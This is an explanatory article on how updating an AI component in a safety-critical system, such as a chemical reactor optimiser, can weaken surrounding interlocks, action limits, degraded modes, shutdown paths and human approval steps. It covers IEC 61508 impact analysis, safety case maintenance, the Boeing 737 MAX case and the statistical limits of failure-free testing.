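# Keeping interlocks, fail-safes and human approval steps working when an AI component in a safety-critical system is updated

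## The safeguards around an AI component and what an update changes

A safety-critical system, such as a car, an aircraft, a chemical plant or a radiotherapy machine, is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Engineers keep such systems safe largely by building protections around the parts that can go wrong. A growing number of these systems contain an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with its prompts, thresholds and settings. It may recognise pedestrians for a car, plan the movements of a robot or choose the temperature of a reactor. Updating the component can weaken the protections even if the protections themselves don't change, because each one depends on assumptions about how the component behaves.

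A safety-critical system with an AI component relies heavily on the safeguards around that component. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study of the field as it stood at the end of 2024, reports that the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, labelled 97 percent of pictures correctly. A common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts errors per picture and the second is usually a rate per hour of operation, but the error rates differ by a factor of more than ten million. The committee concluded that existing learning methods alone cannot close this gap and that the rest of the system has to supply the missing reliability. The textbook chapter *Safety* likewise advises engineers to treat a learned model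 as an unreliable component and make the whole system safe anyway.

### Five kinds of safeguard

An **interlock** blocks or stops a dangerous action when a set condition holds, whatever the AI component commands. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), lecture material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes one on a vessel that separates gas from liquid. If the outlet valve closes by mistake and pressure builds up, a shutdown function closes the inlet valve without involving the controller that normally runs the vessel.

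An **action constraint** limits what the AI component may command, for instance by capping speed, dose or temperature. Robotics has many such constraints. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, gives the example of a robot that is allowed to move at full speed in an empty workspace but may have to slow down when a person comes near.

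A **degraded mode** is a reduced way of running the system when its AI component is faulty, uncertain or switched off. The National Academies committee notes that car companies turn off the autopilot in higher-risk situations, which leaves the driver with an ordinary car.

A **termination path** is the chain of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the system to a stop. In a nuclear power station, detectors measure the reactor's power, logic compares the readings with a limit, and control rods drop into the core if they exceed it. Every link has to work, so the path fails if the rods stick, even when the detectors work perfectly.

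An **approval step** is a point at which a person must agree before the system acts. In radiotherapy, software may suggest a treatment and a physician decides whether to give it. The step protects the patient only if the physician can recognise a bad suggestion and has time to do so.

The five safeguards overlap in real installations. An interlock and a termination path may well close the same valve, so one stuck valve would disable both.

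### Safe states, demands and integrity levels

Each of these safeguards is supposed to leave the system in a safe state, in which the hazard is absent or under control. In a fail-safe design, a failure leads to that state. For example, a spring shuts the fuel valve when the power goes off. Stopping puts a lathe in a safe state, but an immediate stop can cause an accident when a robot is balancing or holding a heavy load over somebody. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alternatives to an immediate stop, including controlled retreat, safe unloading and handover to a human.

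A demand is an occasion on which a safeguard has to act. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that it fails on such an occasion. Multiplying the two gives the frequency of the event that the safeguard exists to prevent:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × pfd

Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a pfd of 0.005, which fails once in 200 demands. With one demand a year, the hazardous event happens about once in 200 years. The pfd depends on the safeguard's own sensors, logic and valves, so an update to the AI component usually doesn't change it. But the number of demands depends on how the process behaves, which a new model may change.

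The international standard for safety electronics, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that see less than one demand a year on average, the levels correspond to these bands:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
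| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

For functions that are called on more often or run continuously, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. Each level applies to a single function, not to a whole plant. The National Academies committee suggests traffic lights as a candidate for SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls for SIL 4. The level also determines how strict the rules are for hardware, software, tools and procedures. These rules matter because the pfd does not capture every kind of failure, and design mistakes are especially hard to include in the calculation.

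Safety engineers usually combine several safety functions, each called a protection layer. In Lundteigen's worked example, an outlet valve on a tank closes unexpectedly once a year. An electronic shutdown function fails on 1 demand in 100, and a mechanical relief valve fails on 1 in 10. Multiplying these figures gives an overpressure frequency of once in 1,000 years.

The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the designer replaced the relief valve with a second electronic function that read the same pressure transmitter, and the transmitter failed on one demand in 200. Both layers would then fail together at least that often, and the once-in-1,000-years figure would become once in 200 years or more often. Shared software, communication links, calibration and power supplies can also make both layers fail together, and a drawing that shows the layers as separate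 boxes doesn't reveal them.

A learned model normally sits in the ordinary control system, underneath the protection layers. Lundteigen reads the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, as not permitting AI in safety functions at all. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, outlines ways to use it there, and standards bodies are working to turn the report into a formal standard. In layer of protection analysis, the usual tabular method for calculating risk reduction, engineers may assume that the control system reduces risk tenfold at best, and not at all if the control system itself caused the problem. They therefore cannot count an AI component in that system as protection against accidents that the component causes.

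### How a model update differs from a code patch

Worry about updates is older than machine learning. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers distrusted them for safety work and preferred hardwired relays, partly because software is easy to modify and each modification might introduce a new fault. Engineers responded with written specifications, code review and prescribed testing, all of which depend on someone being able to read the change.

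When a code patch is made, a reviewer can compare the old and new files to find the altered lines, trace which functions use them, and test those functions against their specification. Patches sometimes have unexpected effects far from the altered lines, but the reviewer knows where to start looking.

Retraining offers no such starting point. Retraining a neural network adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters together, and no individual parameter has a meaning that a reviewer could check. There is also no written specification to check against. The National Academies committee describes the training examples as the specification of a learned component, and adds that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. After retraining, the behaviour may have changed on any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for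 the update, and no changelog lists those changes.

Researchers have a name for the unwelcome shifts. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as a conditional probability:

negative flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right)

An improved overall score can hide new errors. Suppose an old model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test cases right and its replacement gets 9,600, a gain of one percentage point. The new model could have corrected 290 old errors while getting 190 cases wrong that the old model got right, a negative flip rate of 1.9 percent. Those 190 new errors may matter more than the 290 corrections, because the people and devices around the old model had adapted to its known mistakes and nobody has prepared for the new ones.

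According to its title, the study found that none of the signals it examined universally predicts which cases will flip in language models. Its test cases include multiple-choice questions, which are very different from controlling valves and brakes, so the result is a warning to plant engineers rather than a measurement of their problem. In image recognition, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports a training method that consistently reduces negative flips while keeping or improving overall accuracy, but reducing flips does not reveal where the remaining ones are.

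According to the National Academies committee, formal proof methods do not scale to large networks, so these have to be checked by testing, which yields statistics. An error rate measured on a sample holds for inputs that resemble the sample. Learning methods also tend to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, which is a problem because safeguards are needed in rare cases. A test set drawn from a normal year of operation will consist almost entirely of hours in which no safeguard was needed.

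### The kinds of update

"Update" suggests a new model, but plenty of updates leave the model exactly as it was. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* counts sensor recalibration, cloud-service changes and new authority policies among the changes that can invalidate a safety claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds data refreshes, new tools and changes to scaffolding, the ordinary software wrapped around a model. Here an update means any of the following:

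| Update | What is different afterwards | Is the model itself different? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | The parameters, after training on new data | Yes |
| Replacement | The whole model | Yes |
| Online adaptation | The parameters, continuously during operation | Yes |
| New threshold or setting | The score at which the component acts, or the scaling of its outputs | No |
| New prompt, tool or scaffolding | The instructions and software around the model | No |
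| New inputs | The sensors, their calibration or the material the plant processes | No |
| Wider authority | The tasks and range open to the component, or the actions it may take without approval | No |
| Supplier's change | Any of these, on the supplier's side | The user may not know |

A threshold change can be an edit to a single number in a configuration file. Suppose a component hands over to its degraded mode when its confidence falls below 0.9, and an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.8 to reduce needless handovers. The model's outputs stay the same, but the degraded mode no longer starts when confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9.

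An update can also change scaling, which is less obvious. Many learned robot controllers output numbers on an abstract scale, and other software converts them into physical movements using statistics from the training data. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that new statistics shift this scale, so a safety bound set on the old scale needs to be checked again. As an invented example, if 1.0 used to mean 10 centimetres per second and now means 15, an unchanged limit of 0.8 now allows 12 centimetres per second instead of 8.

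The change in the last row of the table is the hardest to manage. A firm that rents a model over the internet sends inputs to the supplier and gets outputs back. The supplier can replace or retune the model under the same name without changing any file on the firm's site. If the firm's change procedure starts only when an engineer submits a request, the update won't trigger it. The first sign may be a shift in the plant's behaviour, which operators may not notice.

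The National Academies committee warns that small changes to training data, parameters, configuration or surroundings can greatly affect a system's behaviour. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to how much checking it needs.

### An invented example: the reactor

One invented example supplies the worked numbers from here on. A chemical reactor runs a reaction that gives off heat. A hotter reactor makes more product per hour, but it also releases heat faster, and beyond some temperature the cooling can no longer keep up and the reaction runs away. A learned optimiser proposes the temperature setpoint, the value at which the control system tries to hold the reactor. Five safeguards surround it:

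| Safeguard | In the invented reactor |
|---|---|
| Action constraint | A cap keeps the setpoint at or below 190 °C |
| Interlock | A trip that is independent of the optimiser acts at 200 °C |
| Degraded mode | A conventional controller, with no learned part, can take over at 175 °C |
| Termination path | A quench stops the reaction |
| Approval step | An operator approves every setpoint move above 2 °C |

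The plant's engineers now have a new version of the optimiser. It is faster and more accurate than the old one, and it tends to run the reactor closer to the limit, where the reactor makes more product. The safeguards keep the same settings, with the cap at 190 °C and the trip at 200 °C. But a reactor that usually runs near 190 °C has less room for a disturbance before the trip has to act. The faster optimiser also leaves people and instruments less time between changes. Even the improved accuracy can weaken a safeguard, because an operator who has seen a thousand good proposals may check the next one less carefully.

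An update begins with an impact analysis, a documented search for everything the change may affect, which the engineers finish before anyone approves the change. They then decide how much scrutiny the change needs, with the most going to high-consequence functions, those whose failure can kill, injure seriously or cause irreversible damage. Some changes also need consent from a regulator or another outside body. Next, the engineers re-examine the safeguards, starting with interlocks and action constraints, then degraded modes and termination paths, and finally approval steps. They then test the updated system, and the tests include promotion gates, which a new version must pass before it replaces the one in service. Release comes last and requires a runtime monitor, which checks the component's inputs, outputs or internal signals during operation and triggers a response, and a rollback, which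 is a way to return to the earlier version. The engineers record the decision in the safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

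## Finding which safeguards a change affects

Before replacing the optimiser, the reactor's engineers need to find out which of the five safeguards depend on how the old version behaves. For each safeguard, they write down how the optimiser must behave for that safeguard to work, then check which of these conditions the new version might not meet.

### The analysis step by step

Finding the affected safeguards starts with a description of the change. It has to cover behaviour as well as files, because "Version 4 replaces version 3" doesn't help anyone check a safeguard. For the invented reactor, the engineers would record that the new optimiser can move the setpoint once a minute instead of once every ten minutes, that it usually holds the reactor at 188 °C instead of 182 °C, and that it needs twice the computing time. They get these facts by running both versions on recorded plant data and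 in a simulator and comparing the results.

They then list every safeguard. The list will probably be too short if the software team writes it alone, because the trip and the quench belong to other departments and the approval step may exist only in a written procedure. The hazard analysis, the list of trips, the control system's configuration and the operating manual each supply part of the safeguard list. Some safeguards appear in none of these sources, such as an operator's habit of lowering the setpoint before maintenance on the cooling water.

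Writing down the assumptions is the hardest step. The cap at 190 °C keeps the reactor below the trip at 200 °C only if the temperature overshoots the setpoint by less than 10 °C. With the old optimiser, which moved the setpoint slowly, the engineers never saw an overshoot above 4 °C. An assumption stated with a number, like this one, can be checked. Many assumptions are never written down because they were obviously true when the system was new. *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, lost about forty seconds after take-off in 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, failed when converting a 64-bit number to fit a 16-bit space. The code had worked on the older rocket, so the developers concentrated on more complex parts and did not revisit its assumptions.

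The engineers next mark each assumption as broken, possibly broken or intact. If they don't know, they mark it as possibly broken. They need a written reason even for marking an assumption as intact, because a mistake there ends the search.

Finally, they decide what to re-verify. They can measure the overshoot again with the new optimiser. If it is too large, they can lower the cap or change the update so that the old assumption holds again, for instance by restricting the new optimiser to one move every ten minutes. Teams tend to forget that they can change the update once they have become attached to the new version.

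### What IEC 61508 requires

For safety software, IEC 61508 makes an impact analysis compulsory. The relevant rules are in clause 7.8 of Part 3, on software modification. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, guidance from a UK industry group, breaks the clause down into things an assessor can check. The main ones apply at every safety integrity level:

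- A modification procedure exists before anybody changes the software.
- Work begins only on an authorised request, which states the reason, the scope and the hazards that the change may affect.
- Somebody analyses the effect on functional safety and documents the result.
- If there is an effect, the developers return to an appropriate earlier phase of the software's lifecycle.
- A plan names the staff and their competence, specifies the modification in detail and sets the extent of re-verification and re-validation.
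- The records link the request, the analysis, the version history and the new test results.

The plan also has to cover every installed copy of the software, which may be spread over many sites.

Clause 7.8 governs software in safety-related systems. The reactor's optimiser belongs to the ordinary control system, so replacing it does not trigger the clause, even if the replacement undermines the trip. A plant that wants to apply the same requirements must do so voluntarily or under another rule. The 61508 Association also expects the analyst to identify which area of the software changes and which other areas it affects. After retraining, the changed area is the whole model, and the affected part may be a valve or a person rather than software. The analyst therefore has to trace assumptions, because a list of software modules would omit most of what matters.

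The second edition, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission on 30 April 2010, is still in force (IEC, 2010). The catalogue entry for Part 3 of the third edition lists it as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition adds requirements on regression testing, the repeating of old tests after a change to catch anything it broke. It will probably not be much more useful for AI components than the second edition is. In the committee draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), software modification stays in clause 7.8, and the material on AI consists of references to outside guidance.

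### Six links from an update to an untouched safeguard

It helps to check six specific links between a change and the safeguards, since most of them do not appear on a wiring diagram. An engineer who asks only whether the change touches the trip will usually answer no and may miss them.

An update can affect safeguards that **share inputs or computing hardware** with the AI component. Suppose the software that enforces the reactor's cap runs on the same server as the optimiser. A larger model takes more processor time, which may delay the cap's check. The IEC draft has an annex on keeping programs on one computer from interfering with each other's memory or timing. If the new optimiser also needs a smoother temperature signal and a technician adds the smoothing at the source, this delays the signal for every safeguard that reads it.

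**Calibration on the old model.** Engineers often set a safeguard's limit, or measure how well the safeguard works, while a particular version of the AI component is running. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested what happens when that version changes in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. A separate emergency-braking system, with no learned part, used a laser scanner to detect obstacles. The researchers ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the braking system, then replayed each run with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before a crash and counted the crashes it prevented.

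The braking system helped every version, but it helped the best driver least. These are the figures for the second and fifth versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without emergency braking | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that braking prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with emergency braking | 0.17 | 0.20 |

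On its own, the fifth version crashed 26 percent less often than the second, but with the unchanged braking system it crashed 18 percent more often. It had learned to avoid many of the situations that the braking system could handle, so the braking system could handle a smaller share of those that remained. A safeguard's probability of failure on demand therefore doesn't depend on the safeguard alone. It is an average over the kinds of demand that arise, and a new model can change their proportions. An engineer who combined the fifth version's crash rate with the braking performance measured on the second would have underestimated the combined system's crash rate by 39 percent, averaged over all traffic conditions.

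The simulated car drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that their numbers carry over to real vehicles. Training also did not always do harm, since the complete vehicle became safer in all four traffic conditions between the first and fifth versions. But the experiment shows that the effect can occur, so developers cannot assume that it won't. The researchers conclude that the whole system needs a new assessment after each change to the learned part.

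**Timing.** In IEC 61508, process safety time is the interval between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. A safeguard must finish acting within that interval. Suppose a cooling failure in the invented reactor heats the contents by 2 °C a minute. The temperature takes nine minutes to reach the trip point from 182 °C but six from 188 °C, so an operator who hoped to step in before the trip has a third less time.

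A change can affect **how often the safeguard is called on**. A disturbance that adds 16 °C used to peak at 198 °C, which did not set off the trip. From the new starting temperature it would reach 204 °C, so the trip has to act. The section on interlocks gives a rate for these extra demands. A drop in demands is also worth checking, because operators get less practice with the safeguard and see less evidence that it still works.

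**The AI component's authority** can grow without anyone granting it more. An operator must approve every setpoint move above 2 °C, so the optimiser can make a 1.9 °C move alone. It needs eight such moves to climb from 175 °C to the cap. At one move every ten minutes, the climb takes over an hour, and somebody is likely to notice. The new optimiser could make the same climb in eight minutes without needing approval or breaking a rule.

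Operators come to rely on how a system usually behaves. The reactor's operators may know that the old optimiser backed off whenever the cooling water got warm, and so have stopped watching the water temperature on hot days. If the new version doesn't back off, the update has removed a check that nobody had written down.

The engineers can now fill in a table for the invented reactor. Each entry is either a reason for concern or a reason the link does not apply.

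| Safeguard | Shared inputs or hardware | Calibration on the old model | Timing | Demands | Authority | Operators' expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action constraint: cap at 190 °C | Runs on the optimiser's server | Assumes the old overshoot of 4 °C | Must check up to ten times as many proposals | Probably blocks more proposals | Optimiser uses more of the permitted range | 190 °C may start to look normal |
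| Interlock: trip at 200 °C | None: own thermometer and relay | None: set from the chemistry | Less time before it must act | Probably more trips | None: optimiser cannot alter it | Frequent trips may look like false alarms |
| Degraded mode: conventional controller at 175 °C | Reads the optimiser's thermometers | Tuned on handovers from 182 °C | Must take over sooner | Number of handovers unknown | None: optimiser cannot block a handover | Less practice at running without the optimiser |
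| Termination path: quench | None: own tank and valve | Tested from 182 °C | Hotter reaction releases heat faster | More often, if trips increase | None: optimiser cannot stop it | Staff may wait for the optimiser to recover |
| Approval step: moves above 2 °C | Screen shows the optimiser's own forecast | 2 °C chosen for ten-minute moves | A proposal may come every minute | Depends on the size of the new moves | Small moves add up without approval | A good record invites less checking |

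Only six of the thirty cells are marked "none". Even the trip, which shares no equipment with the optimiser and whose setting is determined by chemistry, has three entries that need work. The entries are only suspicions so far, and an hour with the simulator may rule out several. The overshoot is a sensible place to begin because the cap depends on it directly.

### Running the search over a safety case

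A thirty-cell table fits on a page, but a real installation can have hundreds of assumptions. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat mention a preliminary safety case for airport-surface surveillance that was about 200 pages long. A good safety case already contains many of the assumptions, and its structure lets software do part of the search.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using a convention called Goal Structuring Notation. The claim at the top might be that the reactor is acceptably safe. Narrower claims support it, such as "the temperature never overshoots the setpoint by more than 4 °C", and the evidence, such as a test report, is at the tips of the branches. If a change invalidates the report, the claim directly above it loses its support, which casts doubt on the claims further up.

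The simplest automatic check compares version numbers. Jaradat and colleagues propose attaching to each piece of evidence a list of the inputs behind it, with their versions. The evidence is out of date if

current version of any input > version on the evidence's list

The reactor's overshoot report lists optimiser version 3 as an input, so the check flags the report as soon as version 4 is installed. If the inputs have their own lists of inputs, the check can trace further back, for example from a fault calculation to the component tests that supplied its numbers. The check only works if somebody has recorded the inputs, and it misses the change if a supplier swaps the model without changing its version number.

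A flag means only that the evidence needs another look. Jaradat and colleagues note that the notation helps an engineer find the right questions, but deciding whether a claim still holds takes expert judgement. Using a method that divides a safety case into modules, they also worked through a fuel-level estimation system from the truck maker Scania. For each part of the design, the engineers write down what it depends on and what it guarantees, then match one part's dependencies to another's guarantees. This forces them to record their assumptions before any change arrives. The method works best for anticipated changes, but a retrained model can change in ways nobody expected.

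Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, go further and turn the evidence itself into something a computer can evaluate. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when a camera-based model sees an obstacle. Its safety case treats a false alarm as a nuisance rather than a danger. The researchers wrote the reasoning behind that claim as a logical formula, which in words amounts to this:

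if the vehicle behind keeps at least its own braking distance, and the model reports an object that isn't there, and the combined sensors also indicate an object close ahead, then the gap behind stays above zero until the vehicle has stopped

Each term has tags such as "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive". When something changes, an engineer searches the tags to find the evidence that may need attention. Where a formula contains numbers, the computer can test it again with the new values. For example, if the vehicle moved to a factory where others follow more closely, the first condition would fail, and a false alarm could cause a collision.

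Cheng and colleagues sort responses to a change into three levels of difficulty. If all the evidence remains valid, the engineer updates the stored parameters and closes the task, perhaps after repeating some tests in case the argument had gaps. If some evidence fails, the team tries to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the model's task changes, for example from drawing boxes around objects to labelling every pixel, people have to rework the argument. The researchers built a prototype that shows invalid evidence in red. It demonstrates that the idea can work, but they did not report how many affected items it finds or misses on a real system. People still have to write the formulas and choose the tags, and a query won't find a dependency that nobody tagged.

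A change in the surroundings can also weaken the safety argument for an unchanged model. Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, examine the claim that developers used enough suitable data. Their method traces a change in the component's input space, the range of situations it may meet, to the datasets and performance requirements that depend on it. They built it into a safety-engineering tool called FASTEN and applied it to a pedestrian detector for automated driving. If a car with this detector started operating in a city with heavy snow, engineers would need to know whether the data contained enough pedestrians in snow and whether the required detection rate still made sense. The method is semi-automated, so safety engineers decide what to do with its recommendations.

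Such tools usually flag too much. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 describing 26 approaches, and found that the approaches tended to mark more of the safety case as affected than really was. Industry still did the work by hand, which was expensive and led to errors. Flagging too much is safer than flagging too little, but an engineer who has to clear many false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

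Only two of the 26 approaches quantify the effect of a change. One is Jaradat and Bate's SANESAM, which uses sensitivity analysis to calculate how far an input can move before the conclusion fails. If a trip is allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 100, and its thermometer, relay and valve fail with probabilities of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.004, the total is about 0.007, so the valve can worsen to 0.007 before the trip exceeds its limit. If more frequent trips wear the valve until its failure probability reaches 0.006, the claim still holds and nobody needs to reopen it. As Cârlan and colleagues describe it, SANESAM avoids false alarms, but it represents every change as a new failure rate for a hardware component. That suits a worn valve far better than a retrained optimiser, which may change the kind of demand placed on the trip or make the operator less attentive.

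Work since 2025, such as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, has mainly added to the list of events that should prompt a search for affected safeguards. Linking data to operating conditions is still a research problem. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes formal links between a dataset and the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system may run, so that an engineer who changes either one could find what the change affects in the other. With all of these methods, people still have to judge whether a claim holds after a change.

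### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was central to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, was conventional software that followed fixed rules, not AI. Its history is relevant because Boeing greatly increased the system's authority during development without updating the safety analysis to match.

MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first intended it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only if the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were both high. Flight tests then showed a handling problem at low speed too, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped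 the g-force condition. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now activate MCAS, and it could act repeatedly.

Boeing's functional hazard assessment, which rates how serious each failure would be, had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated this assessment or the system safety assessment as the design changed. The panel also found that Boeing had not identified how the changes could add to the crew's workload. The US National Transportation Safety Board found the same year that Boeing had tested in the simulator how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved by itself, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. That failure also sets off a stall warning and alerts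 about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots in the tests faced a much easier problem than the crews did later.

In 2020 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the revision to the regulator. The regulator's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

In October 2018 and March 2019, false angle-of-attack readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and 346 people died. At least three of the six links are visible in the record. The function's authority had grown about fourfold, one sensor fed both MCAS and the warnings that distracted the crew, and the hazard rating relied on pilots recognising the problem quickly. If the original assessment had carried the note "assumes at most 0.6 degrees, at high speed only", the 2016 revision would have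 clearly contradicted it.

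## How much scrutiny a change deserves, and why high-consequence functions get more

The engineers at the invented reactor have 24 table entries to look into and can't give them all the same attention. They have to decide which changes get an afternoon in the simulator and which get weeks of testing and an independent reviewer. Safety standards tie that decision to the consequences of failure. Under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. The rating determines how rigorous the checks must be and how independent the checkers must be, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

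### Severe and irreversible harm

If an update stops a plant's production for an hour, engineers can restore the old version. But restoring the software doesn't repair a burst reactor or undo a radiation overdose. Monitoring after release can replace some testing when the possible harm is reversible, but changes that could cause irreversible harm have to be checked before release.

A bad update can also do far more harm than the fault it was meant to fix. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the damage a bad fix can do to reliability has no upper limit. A programmer may remove a fault that shows up once a year and introduce one that shows up every day. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

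How much scrutiny a change deserves depends on how dangerous the alternative is, as well as on how severe a failure would be. Littlewood and Strigini note that surgeons already fail fairly often at some tasks, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk.

### One update, many machines

The new optimiser goes into one reactor, but a car maker can send a new model to a hundred thousand cars overnight, where small differences in failure rate matter much more. A common requirement for airliners is that a critical system has less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. If an update made the failure rate ten times worse, the chance would rise to almost two in three, but no single airline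 would notice the increase because each aircraft would still fail only once in 100 million hours.

Identical copies also tend to fail at the same time, so the first accident leaves less time to protect the others than it would if the machines differed. If every car in a fleet runs the same model and the model can't recognise pedestrians in snow, the whole fleet is unsafe on the first snowy morning. Releasing an update in stages restores some of that time. Salako and Muhammad describe work that ties each stage to a cautious statistical prediction, so that few vehicles are exposed to the risk while evidence is still limited.

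### The last remaining barrier

Take the tank from the earlier example, with one demand a year, an electronic shutdown that fails on 1 demand in 100 and a relief valve that fails on 1 in 10. Suppose an update elsewhere weakens the shutdown so that it fails on 1 demand in 10:

| | Relief valve behind the shutdown | No relief valve |
|---|---|---|
| Overpressure before the update | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100 years |
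| Overpressure after the update | Once in 100 years | Once in 10 years |
| If the shutdown never works | Once in 10 years | Every year |

The update makes overpressure ten times more frequent in both columns, but it adds ten times as many accidents without the relief valve as with it. The bottom row matters more for deciding how closely to examine the update, because it shows how much harm could result from a badly mistaken analysis. With a second barrier, the engineers can be completely wrong about the first and still have some protection.

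Designers have long used simple backups to avoid relying on software. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a software-based primary protection system and a hardwired secondary one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives their target probabilities of failure on demand as 1 in 1,000 for the software and 1 in 10,000 for the hardwired system, so the stricter target applied to the hardwired system. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. An update that weakens the simple backup to a complicated component undermines that design.

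### What failure-free testing can prove

Engineers might hope to avoid this caution by testing the new version until they are sure of it. For modest claims they can. Suppose a function fails with probability p each time it has to act. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 100, the chance of passing 299 tests would be just under 5 percent. An engineer who sees 299 successes and no failure can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the pfd is below 1 in 100. In general:

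n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

For a function that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives a failure-free running time of about 3 divided by the failure rate.

| Claim at 95 percent confidence | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| pfd below 1 in 100 | 299 demands |
| pfd below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 demands |
| pfd below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 demands |
| Less than one failure in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours |

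If a simulated cooling failure takes ten minutes, running 2,995 of them takes three weeks, which is feasible for a plant. Running for three billion hours would take one machine about 342,000 years. A hundred thousand machines running day and night would need almost three and a half years, with no failures or updates during that time.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion through Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should believe that

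P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion. They argued that better mathematics would not help because there is too little evidence. They also cited data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

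The arithmetic depends on assumptions that often fail in practice: every demand has the same chance of failure, one result doesn't influence the next, the tests resemble real use, the tester recognises every failure, and the software doesn't change. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it runs perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fails on the next leap day.

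The assumption that test results are independent is just as doubtful. Salako and Zhao consider an extreme case in which a success is always followed by another success. A system with a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99 percent chance of passing any number of tests, so tests after the first add no evidence. Replaying one recorded cooling failure a thousand times with slightly different noise is close to this case.

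For learned components, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that tests resemble real use. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, measured how often an image-recognition model found the people in road scenes. The model found about 65 percent of them over nearly 25,000 cases. For fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate was 25 percent, based on 22 cases. So few cases hardly affect the overall figure, so a test set with realistic proportions of weather would reveal almost nothing about how the model performs in fog.

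Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers shouldn't calculate statistical failure rates for software, because software faults don't occur at random the way wear failures in bearings do. Littlewood and Strigini defend the statistics, but mainly use them to show how little a test can establish. Both pairs therefore agree that passing tests cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. The problem is worse for a learned component, because nobody can read its logic to make up for the limits of testing.

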